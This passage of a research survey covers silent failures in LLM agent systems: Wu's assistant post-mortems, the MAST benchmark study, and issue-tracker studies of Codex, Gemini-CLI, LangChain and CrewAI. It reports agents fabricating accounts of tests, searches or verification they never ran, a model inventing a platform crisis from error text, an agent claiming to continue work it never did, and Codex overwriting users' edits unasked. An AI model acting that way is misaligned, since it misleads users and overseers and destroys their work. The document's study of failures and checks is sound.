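Another class E incident did depend on an action by the agent. After dealing with an alert, the agent saved a note that the task was complete in HEARTBEAT.md, a file name that OpenClaw reserves. If that file contains text, OpenClaw prompts the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needs attention, then removes the acknowledgement before sending the reply. As a result, the user got no answer to any message for 13 hours. Wu's repair intercepts the model's attempts to write to reserved files. This is a precondition check inside the wide boundary,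 and one of the study's clearest cases of a repair that tests an agent's action before it takes effect.

### The invented platform crisis

Every night a job called "dream" looks for themes across about 290 notes. It uses a model to extract the important points from portions of the notes, and then uses a model to combine those points.

Text copied from the web into the notes contained half of a two-part character code, which is not valid by itself. The program writing the request to the model failed partway through and sent an incomplete request. The adapter, the software that passes requests to model providers, rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

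The job should have recorded a failure at this point. But its logging function printed error messages to standard output, where programs normally write their results, and the script that called the function saved everything printed there as the model's findings. The cache where the second stage looked for points from the notes therefore filled with error messages.

The second stage passed these messages to a model with an instruction to find connections between subjects. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest. There was no such crisis. (The real break-in at Hugging Face came later, in July.)

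The malformed character triggered the failure, and the misdirected error messages amplified it. It stayed hidden because the programs finished normally, the tests passed, and the digest read like any other.

Wu removed malformed characters from the input, changed how the code handles encoding errors, and added warnings about polluted input to the prompt. The most important repair was a three-character code change that sent error messages to standard error, a separate channel meant for them. With that change alone, the request would still have failed, but the second model would never have seen the error. That repair was in a lower layer, the script that handled error messages, so *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents that cites Wu's study, is too pessimistic in describing such failures as ones that no lower layer can catch.

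Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and blames the system, because a model that continues from misleading text is doing what its developers trained it to do. Blaming the system helps show where the chain was easiest to break, but it understates the model's part in the failure. A more careful model could have recognised "Bad JSON" as an error and said so. Wu also assumes that the model's behaviour can improve, since some of the fixes are warnings in the prompt. After Wu introduced one set of warnings, long causal chains and claims that one thing must "therefore" follow from another became 53% to 92% less common in one job. Those figures measure phrasing, though, and the remaining text could still be false.

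The other class D incidents had varied causes. In one, the system stored an alert in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question by telling the user to change a macOS security setting. In another, the model read a list of papers relevant to Wu's project and wrongly announced that the project had released a new version. In the fourth, the call to the model failed, and a simple text filter output leftover headings as a weekly review, while a status file recorded that a model had written it. No model wrote anything false in that case, so the class is not quite as specific to language models as Wu claims.

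The invented crisis, like the loss of Yue's instruction, began in the harness before the model wrote the text that misled the user, so its origin is outside both boundaries. The prompt warnings steer the model, and the other repairs correct code. None of these fixes compares a digest with its sources before the assistant sends it.

### Who noticed the failures

Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of the silent failures. The complaints were mundane, for example that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Unit tests caught almost none, but Wu acknowledges that this is partly inevitable because the study excluded any failure that a test caught. The 70% is also a rough figure, since Wu labels the shares "qualitative" and gives those for two other ways of finding failures only as "high" and "rising".

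Wu also had unusual advantages as a reader, knowing what each job was supposed to produce and setting aside half an hour a week to read the results. A customer who received the same digest would have been less likely to spot an invented crisis.

Reading the output is also little help when a failure produces no output. The longest silent failure in the study lasted 60 days, during which macOS blocked backups to an external drive. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the real one in the operating system's log. The diagnostic tools had helped little because macOS was blocking them too, and Wu's scripts had recorded the tools' empty results as normal.

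Wu now has a model review the previous day's messages, which is an outcome check. The review has found at least one fabrication and several other real faults. It has also had faults of its own, one of which caused it to report a complete text as cut short.

### Why the checks stopped repeats but not first failures

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks in place at the time could have caught them. Those checks could have prevented none of the incidents and would have given partial warning of two. Wu judged that in 13 of the 15 cases (87%), the checks added after the incident would block the same kind of failure in future.

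The difference arises because a check tests the system against a condition that somebody has written down. Before the invented crisis, nobody had considered that a script might save an error message as a finding, so no check covered it. Afterwards, it was easy to state the condition that scripts must send error messages to standard error, and a program can now search every script for violations. In 12 of the 15 cases, the failure involved something that no check had covered, so running the existing checks more often or more carefully would not have helped.

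Even a check on the right subject can test the wrong thing. In a 7 April post, Wu lists 22 places where the running system differed from its description while 610 unit tests passed. One setting limited the model to 12 tools, but the code that chose the tools never read it and sent 18 with every request. The tests checked that such settings existed, but not that they had any effect.

The study includes only failures that every automated indicator missed, so any failure that a governance check stopped would not be among the 15. The zero is therefore very weak evidence of how many failures the checks prevented. The 87% comes from the people who wrote the new checks, who judged what the checks would catch rather than counting what they caught when failures recurred. It also counts partial protection as a success.

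Checks written after a failure can also find faults before they cause trouble, if the faults are of a known kind. In April, notifications failed for three days without logging an error. Wu then wrote a scan for commands that discard errors when sending a notification, and reports that it found 51. Wu therefore tries to turn each lesson first into a general rule and then into an automatic scan of all the code. No failure covered by such a scan had recurred by the end of the study, but the study lasted only eight weeks.

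### Breaking the system on purpose

A check can also pass because it does nothing. The program that ran Wu's governance checks read each check's code from one field of a settings file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran empty code for those 67 checks, so they always passed.

Wu found the 67 through a procedure called sabotage validation. After writing a check, the developer deliberately introduces the fault it should detect, confirms that the check fails, and then removes the fault. For the rule about error messages, this would mean making one script print its errors to standard output and seeing whether the scan reports it. In this case, a new check still passed after the sabotage, which led Wu to the fault in the program that ran it. Sabotage also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

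Grigorev's nightly trial restore likewise tests a backup instead of assuming that it works. But sabotage shows only that a check catches the fault its author thought to introduce. In a broader exercise, Wu injected 16 faults, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected weak points. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu added new checks for the gaps the exercise revealed.

New safeguards can cause failures too. To prevent forgotten jobs, Wu wrote a program that compares the list of active jobs with the Mac's schedule and adds any that are missing. A bug then put duplicate entries in the schedule three times, until Wu stopped the program from making changes. Wu now tries to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one.

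### How far the study can be trusted

The frequencies come from eight weeks of one system, on one computer, with one human operator, and Wu does not claim that they would hold elsewhere. The study also omits failures that were still silent when it ended, so the longest-lasting ones may be missing.

The classification is harder to assess. Wu and Claude assigned the classes without independent coders, and Wu accepts that others might exclude two or three incidents. Claude had also helped build the system and write the post-mortems, and it drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu reports that nearly every failure had a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer, but the protocol required investigators to find all three, which partly explains the result.

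The public repository makes up for some of this. Readers can check the dates and counts, and an independent team could recode all 22 post-mortems. Nothing comparable exists for Replit, Amazon or TV4.

### MAST: failures in benchmark runs

An earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), did test whether different people would classify failures the same way. It examined teams of LLM agents that divide a task among roles such as programmer and tester. Annotators read more than 150 records of these teams attempting benchmark tasks and derived a scheme of 14 kinds of failure, called MAST.

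Three annotators then labelled the same records separately. Their agreement was weak at first, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). After refining the definitions, they reached 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five records. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the rest, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.77. The public dataset, *MAD*, now contains 1,642 records, but its file of human labels has only 19.

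In the April 2025 version of the paper, 42% of the failures concerned the specification and design of the system, 37% concerned coordination between agents, and 21% concerned "task verification". The last category includes stopping too early (7.8%), absent or incomplete verification (6.8%), and incorrect verification (6.7%). These shares don't measure how often a better check would have helped, because Cemri and colleagues classify a failure by where it began, even if a verifier later missed it.

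Some of the verifiers in that study were as superficial as Wu's early tests. ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, produced a chess program that passed every review but accepted illegal moves. The reviewing agent had checked things like whether the code compiled but had not tested the program against the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev without changing the model or the tasks. Clearer descriptions of the agents' roles, a form of steering, raised its success rate by 9.4%. An added verification step, which checked the program against the overall aims of the task, raised it by 15.6 percentage points. Many tasks still failed, and the researchers concluded that reliable teams would need more fundamental redesign. In a later example, Cemri, Pan and colleagues report a 53% improvement after replacing a redundant agent with one the team had lacked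 and giving the agents better memory.

The success rates are now mainly of historical interest, since the main comparison used GPT-4o and Claude 3. The design of the repair trials is still more relevant. Cemri and colleagues could run the same tasks before and after each change, so they could measure the effect of the extra check. Wu has no such comparison for most of the repairs, and one is rarely possible with a live assistant because its notes, messages and web pages change every day.

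## Bugs between model and harness in four public issue trackers

Wu's 22 post-mortems are detailed but all concern one assistant. Chen and colleagues gathered public bug reports about four open-source projects in their July 2026 study, the source of the earlier YES-or-NO parser example. Two of the projects, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, are coding agents that people run from a terminal. The other two, LangChain and CrewAI, are frameworks that programmers use to build their own agents around a model of their choice.

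The study covers only agent-reactive bugs, which depend on a particular model response, though that response need not be wrong. The next section describes ordinary faults in agent software and how developers fix them.

### From 32,373 issues to 255

The four trackers held 32,373 issues. Chen and colleagues kept the 3,037 that had attracted discussion and identified 255 of them (8.4%) as agent-reactive bugs.

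The 8.4% is a share of discussed issues, and many issues don't describe a failure. OpenAI, for example, asks people to propose Codex features by opening issues in its tracker. The 8.4% is therefore not the proportion of agent failures that arise between model and harness. Dividing by all 32,373 issues gives 0.8%, which is no more useful, because the 29,336 issues without enough discussion probably include some of these bugs too.

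Selecting discussed issues suits researchers studying how users and developers argue about a repair, but it probably tilts the sample towards bugs that are hard to reproduce or disputed, since a developer may fix an easy one without much discussion. The sample also excludes closed products. Chen and colleagues name Claude Code as an agent they could not study in this way, and Cursor and Replit's agent, which featured in the cases above, are missing too.

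### What the users saw

Two of the researchers classified each issue independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. The most common symptom was a silent error, meaning a wrong result with no crash, warning or error message, which occurred in 108 of the 255 issues (42%). Another 71 issues involved crashes. In 34, users got a raw error message instead of an answer, in 33 the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work, and in 9 it hung.

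One of the silent errors is a compaction bug in Codex (issue 5957). The harness summarised a long conversation, but the summary omitted edits the agent had already made to the user's files. The agent then made a new plan instead of continuing from those edits. Yue's agent had also apparently lost its user's rule during compaction.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the rest of OpenAI's Codex team, 2025) reports that tests confirmed a general problem: Codex did worse the more often a session had been compacted. The team changed the harness to avoid summarizing summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate. Neither change compares a summary with the files on disk, the check needed to catch the error in issue 5957.

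Repeated actions are easier to notice but can waste a lot of a user's money. In Gemini-CLI issue 5629, the model tried to replace text in a file but quoted the old text slightly wrong, so the editing tool found no match. The agent kept rereading the file and making the same mistake until it reached its limit or the user closed the session. These failed attempts also stay in the conversation and can affect later work.

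### Eight triggers

Chen and colleagues also sorted the bugs by what the model did to set them off.

| What the model did | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | A Codex helper agent disregarded the note giving it a new task and tried to start more helpers |
| Gave a tool arguments the harness couldn't handle | 62 | A call left out the name of the agent it was meant for |
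| Answered in the wrong template | 49 | A model wrote ordinary prose where LangChain expected a line labelled "Action:" |
| Took a valid action that the harness couldn't support | 23 | Codex waited forever after a command timed out |
| Fabricated a statement | 20 | An agent described tests it had never run |
| Returned nothing | 12 | Gemini-CLI dropped the user's latest prompt and continued |
| Overfilled the context | 11 | An agent asked for one database record retrieved ten thousand |
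| Invented a tool or the name of an argument | 11 | A model called a tool that doesn't exist |

The harness strongly affects what the user sees when a model supplies bad arguments. LangChain often passes on the resulting Python error, and 11 of its 12 issues of this kind were crashes. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 were retry loops. CrewAI often treats the error as the tool's output, and in 5 of its 7 issues users saw the raw message. Letting the model try again seems the best of these designs, provided something eventually stops the retries.

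Template conflicts occur mostly in LangChain and CrewAI. Chen and colleagues suggest that Codex and Gemini-CLI have fewer because each company designs its harness and models around similar formats, while a framework has to work with whatever model the user chooses. Some of these reports are also old, so the counts are a poor guide to how often current models make each mistake. The LangChain example used flan-t5-xl, which dates from before models were routinely trained to call tools.

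Bad arguments, wrong templates and invented tools mostly arise at the narrow boundary, and together they account for 122 of the 255 issues, or 48%. This count is rough, because the YES-or-NO bug also arose at that boundary but Chen and colleagues class it as an ignored instruction. The researchers also selected the issues for the harness's involvement, so the share among all agent failures could be much lower.

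### Three bugs step by step

CrewAI lets one agent ask another a question through a tool called `ask_question`, which requires the coworker's name. In issue 668, the model called the tool without a name. The harness set the name to `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, and ran the tool anyway. The tool's code failed when it tried to check how the name began, and the user received the error `'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'`.

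It's hard to tell from that message what went wrong, and the message would not help a model much either. Workarounds shared in the thread helped some users and failed for others. Before running the tool, the harness could have done a simple format check, comparing the call with the tool's list of required arguments and telling the model that the coworker argument was missing.

The same check would have missed the bug in Gemini-CLI issue 3037. To save some code changes with git, the model wrote a commit message, a short description of the changes. The message contained backticks, which programmers use in prose to mark names from the code. The harness passed the message to git through the shell, which runs text between backticks as a command and inserts the output in its place. As a result, the shell removed the marked words from the message.

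Suppose the commit message was "Fix the `parse_date` function" and the harness put it in double quotes. The shell would look for a program called `parse_date`, fail to find one, and leave a commit that reads "Fix the function". If the message contained a real command in backticks, the shell would run it, so a message telling the developer to stop using `rm -rf build` could delete the build folder.

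The commit message was valid text, so a format check would not have rejected it. The harness needed to pass the message to git without letting the shell interpret it, a fix that would correct the code without adding verification. The harness could also check the outcome by reading the saved message back from git and comparing it with the one the model wrote. Both bugs arose at the narrow boundary, but only the missing coworker bug calls for a check on the model's output.

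In Codex issue 6562, the agent said it had run verification steps with DevTools, a web browser's tools for inspecting a page. The user had never given it access to them, and the harness had no record of such a call. In CrewAI issue 3154, an agent with a web search tool returned what looked like search results without having run a search.

The model made up the evidence in both cases, and there was no tool call for the harness to misread, so the false reports belong at the end of the wide boundary. The harness did have information that contradicted them. Chen and colleagues propose tests that compare an agent's account of its actions with the record of them, which would be an outcome check. This is fairly easy for a search tool, because the harness records whether the tool ran, but harder for free text such as "I verified the layout", because a program must first determine which actions the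 sentence implies.

### What happened to the reports

For 62 of the 255 issues (24%), Chen and colleagues found a linked pull request, a proposed change to the harness's code, that the project had merged. In another 39, a developer said the solution was to improve the model. Developers replied to 116 more without saying where the fix belonged, for example by asking for more information. The remaining 38 got no reply from a human developer.

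These bugs are difficult partly because a developer may be unable to reproduce them when the model responds differently the next time. Chen and colleagues recommend saving the response that caused the bug and feeding it to the harness in a test. This would have worked well for the missing coworker bug, without querying the model again.

Users mostly wanted changes to the harness. In 168 issues (66%) they wrote a pull request or complained about the harness, although five of those complaints also blamed the model. This is only weak evidence that they thought the harness was at fault, because a user of Codex can edit the harness but cannot retrain OpenAI's model. Users wrote pull requests in 114 issues, and projects merged them in 43 of those (38%).

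The projects' rules make such merge rates hard to interpret. OpenAI accepts outside code for Codex by invitation only and closes other pull requests without review, so a rejected one may have been good. In *How to contribute*, Google tells people to link every Gemini-CLI pull request to an existing issue and warns that it may close those that don't meet its guidelines. The linking rule should make fixes easier to trace than in a project without it.

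The count of 62 leaves out any fix that nobody linked to its issue. The compaction changes that Tibo announced may be an example, since the announcement doesn't cite an issue. Chen and colleagues would have recorded an issue fixed without a link as unclear or unanswered, so some of the 154 issues in those two groups may have had working fixes.

Grouping the outcomes by trigger reveals a large difference.

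| Trigger | Issues | Merged harness fix | Attributed to the model | Unclear | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad arguments, wrong templates, invented tools | 122 | 45 (37%) | 10 | 50 | 17 |
| Ignored instructions, fabricated statements | 87 | 12 (14%) | 27 | 35 | 13 |
| Unsupported actions, empty responses, overfilled context | 46 | 5 (11%) | 2 | 31 | 8 |

The study doesn't use these groups, but the figures follow from its tables. Developers don't always repair the harness when it is at fault. The last row includes the 23 bugs in which the model took a valid action that the harness couldn't handle. Developers attributed none of them to the model, yet only two got a merged fix.

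How easy a fix is to write probably explains more. The harness can catch a bad argument by comparing the call with the tool's definition, but to catch an ignored instruction, a program would have to understand what the user wanted. In 72 of the 87 issues involving ignored instructions or fabricated statements, the error was silent because the model had produced fluent text in an acceptable form, so the developer had no error message to start from. Differences between the projects may also contribute, since template conflicts come mainly from the frameworks and the published merge counts aren't broken down by project.

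When a developer blames the model for a bug, that is an opinion about the repair, and it can be wrong about the cause. Codex users reported answers that switched language mid-sentence, which looks very much like a fault in the model. According to Tibo, the cause was a bug in the software that constrains which tokens the model may choose, and it affected under 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic had also traced stray Thai and Chinese characters in its models' output to faulty serving software.

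### Which fixes check anything

Chen and colleagues describe five mechanisms among the merged fixes.

| Mechanism | Example | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Argument validation | Gemini-CLI rejects a request to read a file when the path is undefined | Verification (format check) |
| Registry check | LangChain raises a clear error when a model calls a tool that doesn't exist | Verification (format check) |
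| Loop guard | Gemini-CLI stops an agent that keeps repeating itself | Verification (precondition check) |
| Tolerant parsing | LangChain removes a stray "SQLQuery:" before it runs a database query | None of the eight |
| Prompt change | LangChain reminds the model to put its answer in a JSON code block | Steering |

The loop guard is the least obvious of these. It counts as verification here because it compares the agent's behaviour with a rule and can stop the run, though it doesn't test whether an action is correct. Chen and colleagues point out that exact repetitions are easy to detect, but slightly reworded ones are harder.

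They don't report how many fixes used each mechanism, so the share that added verification is unknown. Three of the merged fixes they describe add no check: the removal of "SQLQuery:", the JSON reminder, and the looser reading of YES and NO. A linked and merged fix could therefore have added a check in at most 59 of the 255 issues (23%). The true number may be far smaller, since the examples in the table confirm only three such fixes.

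The format checks catch calls that would have failed anyway, either because the tool doesn't exist or because the file path is undefined. They replace a confusing failure with a clear one, which helps the user and may help the model recover. Although these checks are a form of verification, they don't stop harmful actions that would otherwise have succeeded, such as the deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS.

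More detailed validation could catch more errors, but only if someone has defined what the arguments should look like. Many tools describe their arguments in ordinary language or with a broad type such as "string". The commit message in issue 3037, for example, was a valid string. Chen and colleagues observe that such definitions make it hard to validate a value before the tool runs.

### The dispute over Codex 5807

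In 19 of the 255 issues (7%), users asked for a change to the harness and a developer answered that the model had to improve. Users much more often got no clear answer. But one of the disagreements was about lost work, where the choice of repair has obvious consequences.

The user who opened Codex issue 5807 had edited a file, and Codex overwrote the changes without asking. The user proposed a precondition check in which the harness would record each file's version and check it before applying a patch from the model. If the file had changed, the harness could hold the patch and have the model read the file again. An OpenAI developer replied, "We've tried to do what you've proposed", and said that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". The user suggested other changes to the harness, but the developer had not responded when Chen and colleagues finished their study.

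The user was doing something common. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of the coding sessions in a public collection contained code changes attributed to the user. A harness can reliably detect such a change by comparing two versions of a file, without relying on the model.

OpenAI has also tried to prevent the problem with a prompt. A guide dated 23 September 2025 included a prompt that told the model to "NEVER revert existing changes you did not make unless explicitly requested" (OpenAI, 2025). The prompt in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, which covers later models, repeats this rule and tells the model to stop and ask when it notices unexpected changes. But it also tells the model to ignore changes in unrelated files, and not to end its turn with questions unless it is "truly blocked". It may be unclear which of these instructions applies. The model also has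 to notice an unexpected change before it can follow the rule about them, and the proposed check would detect such changes.

The developer had good reasons for doubt too. A version check on patches protects a file only when the agent uses the patch tool. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that Codex restores files to the previous commit as "clean up". An agent can do that with a git command in the shell, without sending a patch. OpenAI's guide allows the model to edit files by other means if the patch tool isn't working well.

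Rejecting a patch can even make things worse. When a patch fails, Codex asks the model to try again. Tibo describes reports that the model sometimes responded by deleting the file and creating a new one. If it re-created the file from an old copy in the conversation, the user's edits would disappear, even though the harness had correctly refused the patch. A strict check might also be a nuisance, because formatters and other tools often change files. The developer didn't explain in the reply what OpenAI tried or why it was unsatisfactory, so it is unclear whether either problem was the reason.

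Some evidence suggests that better models would help. Tan and colleagues gave nine models 200 programming tasks and, while each agent was working, inserted a small edit that conflicted with the task. A message told the agent that the user had made the change. The average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, the two most successful models without the edits, lost only 1.8 and 1.3 points, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. But stronger models didn't always cope better with the edits, since MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth.

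The experiment is an imperfect test of the dispute. The inserted edits were deliberately wrong, so a good agent had to replace them, whereas the user in issue 5807 wanted to keep their changes. In 63% of the failed runs, the agent left the user's conflicting code in place. The agents also received a message about each edit, which someone working in their own files may not think to send. The results still support the need to detect a change and then decide what to do about it. The harness is better at detecting changes, but the decision has to come from the model or the user.

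So it would make sense to repair both. A version check could warn the model and show it what had changed, instead of just refusing the patch. The model could still get around the check through the shell, but it would at least know about the user's edits before it sent a patch. For the related problem of deleted and re-created files, OpenAI's Tibo promised both to improve future models and, within a week, to limit risky sequences of edits.

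A reply in the forum thread suggests restricting Codex to a separate branch, a parallel version of the code, and combining the results afterwards. If that branch has its own folder, Codex's ordinary edits can't overwrite the user's files, however Codex makes them. The user loses the convenience of working on the same copy as Codex and has to reconcile the two versions.

Overwritten edits also occur outside OpenAI's product. In *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*, a Cursor user reports that the agent often undoes corrections made between requests, and asks that it notice them before it starts. The study's sample did not include Cursor, so this complaint is not in the study's counts.

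In Codex issue 10828, the agent wrote "I'm continuing now" and promised to return with results, but its turn had ended and it did no further work. A user asked for a notification whenever a run stops unexpectedly. A developer answered that they could do little except improve the model through training. Making the agent continue may well require a better model, and the harness can't easily distinguish a premature ending from a deliberate one. But the users have the stronger argument, because the harness can detect when a turn ends and could display that every time. This would be monitoring rather than verification, and it wouldn't complete the task, but the user would know to stop waiting.

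## Ordinary software faults in agent frameworks and how they were fixed

CrewAI users on Windows could not install the framework because it depended on uvloop, a library that doesn't support Windows (issue 1877). The installation failed before any model had produced output, so the bug had nothing to do with how CrewAI reads tool calls. Chen and colleagues excluded such bugs and kept only the 8.4% of discussed issues that a particular model response had triggered. Several broader studies include these bugs, and their counts suggest that much of the repair work on agents is ordinary software maintenance.

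### What goes wrong

Shah, Morovati and colleagues sampled the widest range of projects in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026). They collected 13,602 closed issues and merged pull requests from 40 Python projects and drew 385 faults at random, keeping the mix of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications. They sorted the faults into 34 types in four groups. The largest group, infrastructure and reliability, has 155 faults, including 72 problems with dependencies (the outside code a program relies on) or with the computer's setup, like the one with uvloop. Another of their examples comes from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents. AutoGen's requests failed because it still sent a setting called `request_timeout` after OpenAI had dropped that setting from the library programs use to reach its models.

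Studies of frameworks alone found a similar pattern. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examined 409 bugs with confirmed fixes in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. It classed 52% as general programming faults and 22% as specific to agents. Most of the rest were documentation errors or dependency problems. *A Characterization Study of Bugs in LLM Agent Workflow Orchestration Frameworks* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had earlier covered 1,026 bugs in LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack. Zhang, Zhang and Tan report that 38% of those were logic faults and about 25% were misuse of an API, the interface through which one program uses another.

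Even a fault specific to agents may be an ordinary mistake. In SmolAgents issue 606, a manager agent could not hand tasks to its team because the framework's prompt instructed the model to call the tool with an argument named "request", but the tool required "task". The developers corrected the prompt. A format check would have caught the bad call but left the wrong name in the prompt.

People who build agents with these frameworks make different mistakes from the people who write the frameworks. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,268 posts and code samples from GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forums, excluding the frameworks' own code. Logic bugs, such as calling an unsuitable function or omitting a step, were the most common type, at 23% on Stack Overflow and 30% on GitHub.

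Users of finished coding agents report a different mix of faults. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues classified 3,864 closed bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They attributed 21% to API and integration errors, which include rejected login keys and blocked network connections, 16% to configuration and setup, and only 10% to the model's logic and behaviour.

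That 10% doesn't mean that models rarely cause trouble. Zhang, Dai and colleagues don't normally count an occasional wrong answer as a bug, and they suspect that users report the failures that stop their work and tolerate or correct the rest. Zhang, Zhang and Tan include only bugs with a confirmed fix, and they exclude cases in which the code worked as intended but the model failed at the task. The issue trackers showed that projects merge fixes for badly formed calls far more often than for ignored instructions, so any sample of fixed bugs will tend to miss the failures that developers find hardest to repair.

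### The share at the boundary

Most of these studies have categories close to the narrow or the wide boundary, though none uses those boundaries itself. *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?* (Rahardja, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, also has such categories. It classified 201 issues, each with a developer's patch, from 16 agent systems.

| Study | Category | Definition, shortened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
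| Zhang, Dai and colleagues | Tool/API orchestration, as the bug's location | The part that defines tools, interprets the model's commands, validates arguments and routes requests | 37.6% |
| Zhang, Dai and colleagues | Command execution and parsing, as the root cause | Errors in building, parsing or running a command | 6.8% |
| Rahardja and colleagues | Tool-related issues | Faults in a tool's libraries, settings, code or use | 18.4% |
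| Rahardja and colleagues | Incorrect model output handlers | Faulty parsing, or no code to deal with unexpected output | 8.5% |
| Shah and colleagues | Tooling, integration and actuation | Faults that arise when agents use tools, APIs and outside systems | 16.1% |
| Shah and colleagues | Input interpretation | The program misreads an input, which may be model output or a file | 15.3% |
| Shah and colleagues | Tool invocation | The agent calls a defective tool, or calls a tool incorrectly | 2.9% |
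| Zhang, Zhang and Tan | Action layer | Tools, code execution and delegation to other agents | 15.2% |
| Zhang, Zhang and Tan | Model response incompatibility | The framework fails to parse or join up the model's response | 4.6% |
| Islam, Ayon and colleagues | Parsing bug | A failure while parsing the model's output | 3.6% on Stack Overflow, 0.5% on GitHub |
| Xue and colleagues | None that matches | The four components are data preprocessing, core schema, agent construction and featured modules | No comparable share |

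(The percentages for Shah and colleagues are shares of 385. Their four groups add up to only 370, but using that total would raise each share by less than a percentage point.)

The shares range from 0.5% (a single bug) to 37.6%. Much of this spread comes from how the categories are defined. Categories limited to tool calls or to parsing the model's output are close to the narrow boundary, and all are below 9%. Categories that include whole tools and outside services cover more of the wide boundary and range from 15% to 38%. Input interpretation is large for a parsing category because it also covers files and database records that no model wrote.

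In AutoGen issue 6308, the framework closed its connection to a search service too early, so later calls to the search tool failed, however well the model wrote them. This tool bug falls inside the wide boundary but not at the narrow one.

### One bug under five schemes

LangChain issue 31511 helps show why the labels don't match. A model can send a tool call in pieces as it writes. Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, sent a first piece that named the tool `search` and began its arguments with `{"query":`. The next piece held the rest, `"test"}`, but not the tool's name or the call's identifier. LangChain failed to join the pieces, and neither was a usable call by itself. The developers added code to join such pieces, a sensible repair that, like the looser YES-or-NO parser, adds no check.

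This is a clear failure at the narrow boundary. Zhang, Zhang and Tan class it as model response incompatibility. They put output parsers in the Intelligence layer, which accounts for 25% of their bugs, so it is probably not counted in the 15% for the Action layer, even though a tool call failed. Rahardja and colleagues would class it as a faulty output handler, which they also separate from tool-related issues. Shah and colleagues would probably call it input interpretation.

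The remaining two schemes are harder to apply to this bug. Zhang, Dai and colleagues list output parsing under "LLM Reasoning & Planning", which contains 6.4% of their bugs, but they assign the interpretation of the model's commands to tool orchestration, so the bug could fit either category. If a programmer had asked about it on Stack Overflow, Islam, Ayon and colleagues could have labelled it either a parsing bug or an API bug, since the API type includes faults inside a library.

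### Why an average would mislead

Pooling the bugs from all six studies into one figure would give the study by Zhang, Dai and colleagues more than half the weight, because its sample is larger than the other five combined. Claude Code supplied 61% of that study's reports, so the result would depend heavily on one product. Fault types also vary by product, with tool orchestration accounting for 41% of the Claude Code bugs but 30% of those in Gemini CLI.

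Giving each study equal weight would not help either, because the samples represent different things. A post on Stack Overflow often comes from someone who is still getting an agent to work, while a commit on GitHub (a saved change to the code) usually belongs to a program that already runs. Islam, Ayon and colleagues think this is probably why they found more parsing bugs on Stack Overflow. Zhang, Zhang and Tan took only 100 of their 419 candidate issues from LangChain, to stop it from dominating. They say they aimed to build a taxonomy, not to estimate how common each bug is.

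The samples also overlap. LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen appear in several of them, so a single bug could enter an average more than once.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues inferred each bug's location from the report and discussion, without reproducing the bug. They warn that a hidden error in an earlier command can lead people to blame the wrong part of the system. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026), a study of five frameworks, found that API-related causes recur across several kinds of symptom, so a symptom is weak evidence of where the fault was. Reproducing bugs would give better evidence but is slow. Rahardja and colleagues spent about 500 person-hours on their 201 issues and reproduced 50.

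The share of agent failures that occur at the boundary depends on which failures are sampled. Chen and colleagues selected failures that involved the model, and about half of these occurred at the narrow boundary. In samples that also include installation problems and mistakes in the manual, the nearest categories mostly account for less than 10% each.

### What developers changed

*SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) studied the repairs. It sorted the fixes for 930 bugs from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums into 23 patterns. Some bugs needed more than one fix, so there were 1,025 fixes in total. The study is not independent of *When Agents Fail*, because the two papers share two authors and collected their GitHub and Hugging Face material in the same way.

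| Fix pattern | Example | Share of fixes | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an external resource | Correct an access key or a server's address | 23.3% on Hugging Face's forums | None of the eight |
| Add an operation | Insert a missing step, such as loading the data | 13.1% on Stack Overflow | None of the eight |
| Add an argument | Set a value explicitly because the default was unsuitable | 9.9% on Stack Overflow | None of the eight |
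| Change a version | Require a release of a library that works with the others | At most 13.1% on Stack Overflow | None of the eight |
| Change the prompt | Reword an instruction to the model | 5–7% | Steering |
| Add a precondition check | Test that an input exists before using it | At most 13.1% on Stack Overflow | Verification, if it tests an agent's action |
| Add exception handling | Catch an error so that the program can continue | Low, and in only one library | Depends on the handler |

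The two upper limits follow from the ranking. Added operations were the most common pattern on Stack Overflow, so no other pattern can have exceeded 13.1% there. Islam, Raza and Wardat describe version changes as frequent, especially in LangChain, which released more than 45 versions in 2025. (They also quote a figure of 17.6% for version-related fixes, but it comes from an older study of deep-learning software.)

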